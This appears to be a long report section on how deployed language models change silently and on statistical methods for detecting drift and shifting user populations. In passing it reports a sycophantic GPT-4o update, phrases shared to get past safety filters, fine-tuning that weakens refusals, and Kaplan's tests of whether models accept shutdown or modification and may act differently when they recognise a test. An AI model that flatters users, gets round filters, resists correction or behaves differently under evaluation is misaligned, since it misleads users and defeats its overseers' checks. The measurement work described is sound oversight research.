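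The prompt change had gone through several weeks of internal testing, but one test showed a 3% drop only after engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. Many employees had also been using different builds of the program from the one customers had (InfoQ, 2026), so even heavy daily use inside the company was weak evidence about the public version.

Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files from Claude Code, with nearly 235,000 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. This is better evidence than most complaints contain. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but that the symptoms match closely. Laurenzo could do this because the logs recorded what the tool did at each step, while an ordinary chatbot user has much less to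 analyse.

None of the three changes affected the API, so anyone testing the same models there during those weeks would have found nothing wrong, even with a perfect test.

### Aliases that move to a new version

When a provider points an alias at a new version, every earlier change can arrive at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has kept the API name deepseek-chat available since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name in 19 months. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, so a careful customer could have followed them, but the customer's software would have kept requesting the same model name.

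Kirgis and colleagues also used an alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, when they measured the reversal between August and October 2025. Users of an alias should expect some change over two months, but probably not one that large. The researchers reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and their results don't show whether new weights, a new prompt or some other change caused the reversal.

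The best-known evidence of drift is older, and people often misdescribe it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. By June, GPT-4 had started to call almost every number composite, and because half of the numbers were prime, it did about as well as a coin toss.

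Much of this fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded when asked to think step by step. In March it did so, with answers that averaged 638 characters, but in June it usually gave only a yes or no. Without that request, GPT-4 scored 60% in March and 51% in June, a fall of 9 points instead of 33.

The result for programming is open to a similar criticism. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version also made more formatting mistakes. A correct program fails such a test if the model surrounds it with the marks that make code display neatly in a chat window. Part of the measured decline therefore came from a change in format, which is poor evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The change could still break customers' software that ran the code without cleaning it up first.

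Chen and colleagues found this drop by comparing two dated snapshots, so only a customer whose alias moved from one to the other would have seen it as a change in a single model. Chishti and colleagues incorrectly cite the drop as happening without any version change.

### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how much providers disclose about these changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions for these companies, on topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety reports. A separate set of four questions covers seven hosts that serve other companies' models, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

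The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. These totals combine different things, such as how long a provider supports its models and whether its changelog is machine-readable, so the individual answers are more useful.

Eight of the nine providers publish a changelog or release notes, mostly about new models and prices. Far fewer describe changes in an existing model's behaviour, and only two flag changes that matter for safety. Of the seven providers that also run a chatbot, only Mistral includes the chatbot's updates in its developer changelog.

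The most important finding concerns Abraham and Bucknall's "chain of custody". In a criminal trial, this record shows that the item in court is the one the police collected. For an AI model, it would show that the system now answering users is the one described in the safety report. An outsider would need to know exactly which snapshot the provider tested, have access to it, and have enough detail to repeat the tests. They would also need a way to confirm that the API was serving that snapshot with the same prompt and filters.

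None of the nine providers makes this possible. Seven publish numerical safety results, and six document new safety evaluations for major releases, so a lack of testing isn't the cause. Only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, but some of the figures for dangerous abilities in its report on Opus 4.7 are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is a cautious way to estimate danger, but nobody outside the company can reproduce those figures on the public model.

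The more common problem is that a report does not identify the model version tested. OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5, for example, gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots produced them. Even if it did, customers would still have to trust the provider, because the provider writes the model name returned with each answer.

One host, Replicate, comes closer to a solution by labeling each deployment with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file's contents and changes if they do. Someone who records the hash during a test can check later whether the host lists the same files. Other companies could do the same, but a hash of the weights alone would not cover the system prompt, the filters or the router. Customers would also still have to trust that the host was running the files it listed.

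The scorecard has weaknesses. One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The number of providers that document behaviour changes is four in the text but three in the code printed beside it. The researchers also list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage but treat names of that generation as fixed versions elsewhere. Neither inconsistency affects the chain-of-custody result, for which they searched specifically for counterexamples.

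A low score is also not evidence of carelessness, because Abraham and Bucknall measured only what outsiders can see, and a provider could keep excellent records privately. Outsiders would struggle to find out by testing, partly because six of the nine restrict benchmarking in their terms of service.

### Why providers make changes without notice

The best reason for a quick change is that something is already going wrong. If OpenAI had been required to run a full evaluation before editing GPT-4o's system prompt on that Sunday night in April 2025, the sycophantic version would have stayed in place longer. The same requirement would have delayed xAI's repairs to Grok and most of Anthropic's rollbacks.

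Providers also have to respond to misuse. If people start sharing a phrase that gets past a safety filter, the provider will want to block it before it spreads. A precise description of the fix could help those people find the next gap, so the provider has good reason to keep the details private. It has less reason to keep the whole change private, because an attacker learns very little from a notice that a filter changed on a certain date.

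Many other changes look too small to mention. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since concluded that no launch is small and promised to announce subtle updates too.

Customers tend to distrust changes that save time or computing power. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. During the Claude Code complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that computing power was a constraint across the industry, but that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. That account appeared seven weeks after the first of the three changes. Anthropic also deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered the default effort, although it expected the loss to be slight and let users reverse the change. Customers cannot check where a provider draws the line between such a trade and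 a degraded model.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist firm disclosure rules because the rules would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes. Yet most of the reasons for making a change quickly do not prevent the provider from recording it afterwards, and the provider may need that record as much as its customers do. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its infrastructure, and its engineers did not immediately link them to the traffic change they had made that day.

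## How risk changes when the users change and the model does not

Even a complete record of changes to a system would not show a change in who uses it. Suppose a provider leaves a model and the rest of its system unchanged for a year. The model has three groups of users, and it gives a seriously wrong or harmful answer in 0.1% of conversations with people writing office documents, 0.5% with people asking about money or the law, and 2% with people asking about their health.

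| Group | Failure rate | Share at release | Share a year later | Adds to overall rate at release | Adds a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office writing | 0.1% | 70% | 50% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Money and law | 0.5% | 20% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.125% |
| Health | 2% | 10% | 25% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| Overall | | 100% | 100% | 0.37% | 0.675% |

The overall failure rate rises from 0.37% to about 0.68%, an increase of more than four-fifths, but a regression test would give the same score as before. At a million conversations a day, daily failures rise from 3,700 to 6,750. If the number of conversations has also tripled, there are 20,250 failures a day.

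Banks calculate their overall default rate on loans by multiplying each risk group's default rate by its share of borrowers and adding the results, as in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023). A bank whose borrowers move into the riskier groups will have a higher default rate even if its model rates every group correctly.

### The population stability index

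A lender can't wait two years for defaults to reveal that its borrowers have changed. It therefore compares current applicants with the people whose data it used to build the model, usually with the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The three groups in the example give:

- Office writing: (0.50 − 0.70) × ln(0.50 / 0.70) = 0.067
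- Money and law: (0.25 − 0.20) × ln(0.25 / 0.20) = 0.011
- Health: (0.25 − 0.10) × ln(0.25 / 0.10) = 0.137

The total is about 0.22. When a group shrinks, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and a fall in one group never cancels a rise in another.

Lenders usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as no real change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a sign that the model may need rebuilding. The example falls in the middle band, even though its failure rate has nearly doubled.

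Potgieter and colleagues trace these cut-offs to a 1994 text by Lewis and call them arbitrary because they ignore sample size and the number of groups. In a simulation with 50 borrowers and no real change, the PSI still reached 0.25 about 24% of the time with ten equal groups, but only 2% of the time with five. A small deployer with a few dozen conversations a week would get similar false alarms. A provider that samples a million conversations would avoid these, but its result would still depend on how it grouped the conversations.

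The formula also leaves out the failure rates. If health had shrunk from 70% of use to 50% while office writing grew from 10% to 25%, the PSI would again be 0.22, but the overall failure rate would have fallen from 1.51% to 1.15%.

Growth in a rare and dangerous use is harder to detect with the PSI. Suppose the model fails in 10% of conversations of one kind and 0.1% of all others, and the first kind grows from 0.1% to 1% of use. The overall failure rate goes from 0.11% to 0.20%, about the same proportional rise as in the main example, but the PSI is only 0.02, too low to prompt action from a provider that relies on the customary cut-offs.

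In *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe a different measure that would catch this, the largest proportional change in any group's share. It is 150% in the main example and 900% in the rare one. They warn that it reacts strongly to small groups, which is a nuisance for a lender but probably an advantage for a provider worried about rare harms.

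If the provider knows each group's failure rate, it can also use the harm it will accept to decide when to investigate. Potgieter and colleagues show that the overall failure rate can change by at most the largest change in any group's share, multiplied by the sum of the groups' failure rates. In the main example, those rates add up to 2.6%, so to be sure that the overall rate stays within 0.1 percentage points of its starting value, the provider would have to investigate once any group's share had moved by about 4 percentage points.

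### How the use of AI has moved

ChatGPT's use has changed almost as much as use did in the invented example. OpenAI and academic partners studied about 1.5 million conversations and found that 73% of use in June 2025 was unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. The PSI for this shift, with work and non-work as the two groups, is about 0.17.

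Grouping the same study's data by topic gives a lower figure. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of use and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If all other topics form a third group, the PSI is about 0.10. Splitting a group can raise the PSI but never lower it, so a provider could get a reassuring number by using broad groups.

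Claude's use changed less, over a shorter period. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations in its chat product between November and February, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. The PSI for this change is about 0.045. Coursework fell partly because some students were on winter break, and a wave of new sign-ups brought in more casual users.

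The difference between weekdays and weekends is larger than that. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions and seek more emotional support. The change in personal use gives a PSI of roughly 0.08. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A provider should therefore compare whole weeks, preferably from the same season, to avoid mistaking regular weekly and seasonal changes for drift.

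Trends in how people use a model can also reverse. Claude users had been handing over more whole tasks, but by November 2025 they had moved back towards working through tasks with the model (Anthropic, 2026). The company thinks its own new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, may have caused this.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had grown to more than a billion users by August 2026, and that in France and Czechia the share of messages from people aged 35 or over had risen by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Existing users also change how they use it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The mix of uses would therefore probably keep changing even if a provider stopped accepting new users.

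The fastest change has been towards agents, systems that carry out work themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating programming and other work. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who set it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once.

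This shift looks larger when measured by output than by number of users, so a provider that counted only users would greatly underestimate how much work its agents do. Fewer than 1% of individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced 16.5% of their output. Among organisations' users, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of their output.

A quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people did so daily, according to EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that more than 580,000 health messages a week in the United States came from places over 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. Some of those users may have no one they can easily ask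 to check an answer. These figures cover one period, so they do not show how fast health use has grown. The clearest sign of growth is limited to work, where OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing tasks.

**Emotional support and long conversations.** Only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations in the 2025 study were about relationships and personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. But the same share of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages would be nearly 50 million a day. The Nightly also describes growing concern about people who develop harmful thoughts after talking with a chatbot for hours. Providers have published little about the length of conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether such long sessions are becoming more common.

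**Minors.** OpenAI's growth figures leave out users under 18. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages in the 2025 study, which covered only adults. That makes it likely that many 16-year-olds use the product too. There seems to be no published figure for how minors' use has changed, but if many have joined, a release test for an adult product could be badly out of date.

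### What better tools and prompts add

A model can also become more capable without new training. A release test measures what the model can do with the prompts and tools the testers had, and people keep finding better ones.

A better prompt can be as short as one sentence. In Chen and colleagues' prime-number test, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy by 24 points in March 2023 but not at all in June. Testers therefore can't assume that a prompting method will work equally well on another model.

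Tools help partly by letting a model check its work, and a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly improve the chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If mistakes are independent, it completes the task 35% of the time. If running its own code lets it find and fix half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 95% of the time and completes the task 60% of the time.

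Measured gains from tools are hard to separate from other improvements. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench jumped partly because of a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and partly because the grading was corrected.

People also learn to use a model better. In Anthropic's March report, conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users. The gap was about 3 points when the company compared people doing the same kind of task, and 4 when it also allowed for differences in model, type of use and country. Better prompting could plausibly explain the gap, but people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would make the remaining long-term users look more skilled. The results also depend on Claude's own judgment of which conversations succeeded.

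People can share effective ways of using a model. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used "skills", shareable sets of instructions for complex work. Sharing helps with ordinary work, but it also lets someone use a dangerous method they could never have devised. For dangerous abilities, the best method in circulation therefore matters more than the average user's gain. An old score on a test of such an ability is a lower bound on what the model could do, and the gap between that score and what people can now get from the model may widen as tools improve.

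### Measuring use without reading every conversation

A lender sorts applicants into groups using application forms, which collect the same facts from everyone. Chatbot users write free text, and staff can't read most of it for privacy reasons. Providers therefore use AI models to label the conversations, then study the totals for each label.

The accuracy of such labels depends on the model that assigns them. Johnston and colleagues tested their labels for users' occupations on a small sample of employees that included engineers and sales staff, and the model assigned the expected label to more than 90% of each group. This is encouraging, but these employees are probably easier to classify than the public.

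Labelling errors matter most for rare uses. If 1.9% of conversations are about personal feelings, and the labelling model finds them all but also mislabels 2% of the other conversations as being about feelings, the provider will measure 3.9%, about twice the true share. The provider can correct for this if it knows the error rate, which it can estimate by having people read a small sample of conversations from users who have agreed to it.

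A fixed list of labels also misses any use that nobody thought to list. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find such uses. An AI model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups summaries with similar meanings and describes each group, so staff can study the groups without reading the conversations. They could find, for example, that people had started using a writing assistant to interpret blood tests.

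The PSI needs the same groups in both periods, so it does not work with new groups formed each month. A sensible provider would use a fixed list of categories to follow trends and clustering to find uses the list misses. When a new use appeared, the provider could add a category and relabel the older conversations.

Privacy rules can hide small groups. OpenAI's 2025 study reported results only for groups of at least 100 users. That hardly matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but under the same rule a deployer with 5,000 users would see nothing about any group smaller than 2% of them, such as a few dozen teenagers using a product for adults.

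Measurements can change even when use has not. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a credit model counts recent enquiries about a customer. If a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, its enquiries make everyone look riskier. Anthropic has a similar problem because Claude Code splits programming work into smaller requests, which the company's system counts as separate tasks. Programmers who switch to Claude Code can therefore change the apparent mix of tasks while doing the same work. When a provider changes its labels or counting method, it should apply the new method to an old sample before concluding that people have changed.

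Topic alone is a poor guide to risk. A question about the safe dose of a painkiller carries more risk when it comes from a distressed teenager than when it comes from a nurse. A provider also needs to know the user's likely age, the length of the conversation, which tools the model can use, and whether anyone will check the answer before acting on it. The deployer often knows more about these than the provider does. For example, a hospital knows that nurses use its assistant, while the provider may see only the text.

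Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design and run their own studies of how Claude is used through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). OpenAI publishes regular usage figures, but its *Signals individual data* leaves out company accounts and Codex, and therefore much business use.

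### When old test results can be reweighted

After some changes in use, the provider can estimate the new overall failure rate without running another test. It multiplies each group's old failure rate by the group's new share and adds the results, as in the opening example. This works if the original test reported each group separately and the failure rate within each group has stayed the same. If the provider had published only the overall 0.37%, outsiders could not have calculated the later 0.68%.

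Reweighted results are less precise when a small group grows. Suppose the provider tested 10,000 conversations in proportion to use, including 1,000 about health. If health then grew from a tenth of use to a quarter, the margin of error on the overall rate would rise from about 0.12 percentage points to 0.23 after reweighting, because the same 1,000 conversations would determine a quarter of the result. The provider could fix this by testing a few thousand more health conversations, without repeating the other tests.

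| What changes | Are the old results still useful? |
|---|---|
| More of a use that the test covered well | Yes, after reweighting |
| More use with the same mix | Yes for the failure rate, but there are more failures |
| The same topics, but younger users or another language | Only if the test reported those users separately |
| Much longer conversations | Not for the later parts of a conversation |
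| Agents that act, where people once asked questions | Hardly, because the model can now fail in new ways |
| A use that did not exist at release | No |
| Better tools or prompts for a dangerous ability | Only as a minimum |

The PSI is infinite for a use that did not exist at release, because the formula divides by that use's old share, which is zero. An infinite value is appropriate here because there is no old result to reweight, although du Pisanie and colleagues treat it as a flaw. The provider has to write new test questions, much as a bank does extra analysis before it uses a model for a new purpose.

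A shift to longer conversations and tasks is harder to notice, because the topic may stay the same. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step and the steps are independent, a task of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. But an early mistake often leads to others, so nobody can reliably calculate the risk of a long task from a test of single answers. The FDIC text recommends that banks watch for cases near the limits within which a model works well. Similarly, a provider that had tested conversations of up to 20 turns could count how many now run longer.

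Anthropic's data give some idea of how much of a change in use reweighting can account for. Almost all the work tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier ones, so a broad test from the previous year would have covered most of the topics. But people can also change how they do the same task. In its June report, Anthropic compared how much Claude decides for itself in Claude Code and in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and a third from a different mix of outputs. The gap remained when the company compared conversations that used the same model. The comparison was between products, not over time, but if users of one product changed in the same way, reweighting by type of output would account for only about a third of the change.

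## How to tell a real change from noise

Reweighting old results doesn't remove the need to eventually test the system again. The new score will almost never match the old one exactly, even if nothing has changed. Before acting on a difference, the provider needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

The serving software usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

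In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

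The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions. How busy the server is therefore slightly alters the calculation, which can change the reply when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines wrote software that keeps the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test, the best version of the software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

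The number and type of chips can also change a model's output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

The choice of questions also adds noise, because a different sample would have given a different score. The grader adds noise too, particularly if it is an AI model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation in one snapshot's answers but does not show that the provider is still serving that snapshot.

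### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model gave a harmful answer to 2% of test questions at release, and the provider wants to know if the rate has risen to 4%. The provider accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The number of questions needed in each run is roughly:

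n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 questions per run.

Many tests are much smaller than that. With 200 questions per run, the provider would expect four failures at release and eight later, and usually couldn't tell the doubling from luck. The 20 to 50 tasks Anthropic suggests for a first regression test can show that something has broken, but not a change of this size. Detecting a smaller rise in the failure rate, from 2% to 3%, takes about 3,800 questions per run, and Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000.

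These figures assume that the questions are independent. Testers often reword one question several ways to get more answers without writing new questions, but a model that fails one wording will probably fail the others. In Kaplan's data, this correlation tripled the variance of some comparisons. With three times the variance, the provider would need about 3,400 answers instead of 1,140.

Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number needed. Only the questions on which the versions disagree help show which is worse. Suppose the old version fails 2% of the questions, and the new version fails three-quarters of those plus another 2.5% that the old version passed. The new failure rate is 4%, as before, but the versions disagree on only 3% of the questions. The provider now needs about 590 questions, roughly half as many. Using the same questions would barely reduce the number if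 the two versions' failures were unrelated, but successive versions of one model usually share weaknesses.

Pairing works best if the provider can still run the old version beside the new one. Otherwise the provider has to rely on stored answers, and the servers may have changed since those were recorded. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

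### What a clean result can rule out

When a test finds no failures in n trials, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives this result. After 3,000 trials with no failures, a rate of up to about 0.1% remains possible at 95% confidence.

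For a product with a million conversations a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, which is impractical if people have to check the answers. The rule also works only if the trials resemble real use, so three thousand polite questions about chemistry provide very little evidence about what a determined attacker could get.

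A comparison that finds no significant difference can also miss a real one. If both versions fail 2% of 1,140 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so the true failure rate might have risen by half. A report of "no change" should therefore include how large a change the test could have missed.

### The cost of looking every week

A provider that tests for a change at the 5% level every week will get an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year from a model that never changes. If the weekly results are independent, the chance of a year with no false alarms is about 7%. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

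The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each allows a false alarm about 0.1% of the time. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%. But the stricter test needs about 2,500 questions a week to keep the same power, more than twice as many as before.

A sequential test is more economical because it accumulates evidence from one week to the next. One version is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. The provider keeps a running score and updates it after every answer:

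1. A failure adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.04/0.02, because failures are twice as likely at a 4% rate as at 2%.
2. A pass subtracts 0.021, because passes are slightly less likely at 4%.
3. The score never goes below zero.
4. If the score reaches a set threshold, such as 5, the provider investigates.

While the failure rate stays at 2%, passes keep bringing the score back towards zero, but at 4% the score climbs. With a threshold of 5, a false alarm occurs about once every 28,000 questions, and a rise to 4% takes about 540 questions to detect on average. A provider that asked 80 randomly chosen questions a day would get roughly one false alarm a year and notice the rise in about a week. This calculation assumes that the provider already knows the 2% rate accurately, which requires a large test at release.

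### Kaplan's measuring instrument

Studies of behavioural drift often report a single failure rate without saying how precise it is. Kaplan's October 2026 study uses a better practice from laboratories, which check a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight.

Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. There were three sets of questions:

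- Thirty questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model declines money, access or independence that its task does not require.
- Thirty more, also in six wordings, on whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- Thirty-five clearly harmful requests from a public benchmark, which it should refuse.

To measure the noise, Kaplan had each version of each model answer every question in two separate runs. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. With a conventional 95% interval, 2 of the 40 versions wrongly appeared to have changed, which is the number expected by chance. Very little of the noise came from the AI model that labelled the answers. When it labelled 600 of them a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Any extra money for such a test should therefore go towards more questions before a better grader.

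To create models with known differences, Kaplan trained copies on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan always compared these models with a copy trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of the extra training. This mattered because training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. That result comes from a comparison Kaplan had not planned in advance, but it agrees with earlier research and suggests that deployers can weaken a model's refusals even by training it further on harmless data.

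Qwen's answers to the self-interest questions varied little when it reasoned first, so the instrument could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points. For Llama, and for Qwen without reasoning, the smallest detectable shift on the same questions was about 6.5 to 11 points. On the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so the instrument could miss a fairly serious loss of safety.

The table shows how far each model's rate of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions fell, in percentage points.

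| Share of harmful advice in training | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Kaplan could say with some confidence that Qwen had shifted by no more than 3 points at 75% harmful advice with reasoning on, but that limit applied only to the setting tested.

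Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the damage. In a separate experiment at 75%, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning and only 5 after 256 tokens, a few sentences' worth. Even meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, seemed to hide some of it, though that result is less certain. Qwen reasoned towards an unacceptable position and then gave an acceptable answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so it does not appear to have been planning harmful answers and then covering them up. Reasoning may hide the damage because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason.

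A single overall score would also have hidden the problem. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan trained Qwen entirely on harmful advice and averaged its results over seven traits. The average did not change detectably, although the self-interest result fell by about 18 points.

The study demonstrates well how to measure drift, but it is much weaker evidence about how frontier models drift. Kaplan deliberately damaged small models, whereas a provider's update would normally include some safety training. Most of the figures for the share of harmful answers come from one training run each. All the questions were in chat format and looked like tests, so the method could fail on a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

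### Cheaper ways to notice that something changed

A customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare its new answers with its old ones, on any subject, without measuring its safety. Ordinary benchmarks are an expensive way to do this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

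**Model equality testing.** Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the API, and ten from a reference. The reference can be the published weights of an open model, or the same API at an earlier date.
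3. Take the answers to each prompt two at a time and count the positions at which they match.
4. Compute a distance: the average match within the reference answers, plus the average match within the API's answers, minus twice the average match between the two sets. If both come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and compute the distance again, many times. If the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the two sources differ.

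In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77%. Gao and colleagues then used a stricter version to check 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one host, that were supposed to be running Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights, and one of these was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

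The test has trouble detecting subtle or partial changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that it detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the host sent only a fifth of requests to a compressed version. It might therefore miss a fault like Anthropic's in August 2025, when at worst 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Differences in serving software can also produce a large distance even when the weights are unaltered, so some of the 11 endpoints may have been running the correct model.

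Other methods that use only text did no better at detecting compression. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about half the time, as random guessing would be. Compression barely changed benchmark scores, and on one difficult science test a compressed model scored higher than the original.

**Log probability tracking.** Some APIs return an answer together with the probabilities behind it, usually as logarithms. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates for that token. They repeat this several times, average each candidate's log probability, and compare the averages with earlier ones by the same shuffling method. Because almost any further training slightly alters all of a model's weights, even this meaningless prompt can reveal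 a change made for an unrelated purpose. The method could detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter return log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies any gap. If one token's score is ahead by 0.01, its probability is 50.2% at temperature 1 but 99.995% at temperature 0.001. A tiny change to the weights can therefore break the tie, and a prompt that used to get two different answers starts getting only one.

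To find these prompts, the researchers send many short candidates three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer. They then send each chosen prompt 50 times for reference, and three times at every later check. A prompt with a perfectly even tie will give three identical answers by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough. Five such prompts would all do so by chance in about one in a thousand checks, which is still about nine times a year if the checks are hourly. During live monitoring, the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

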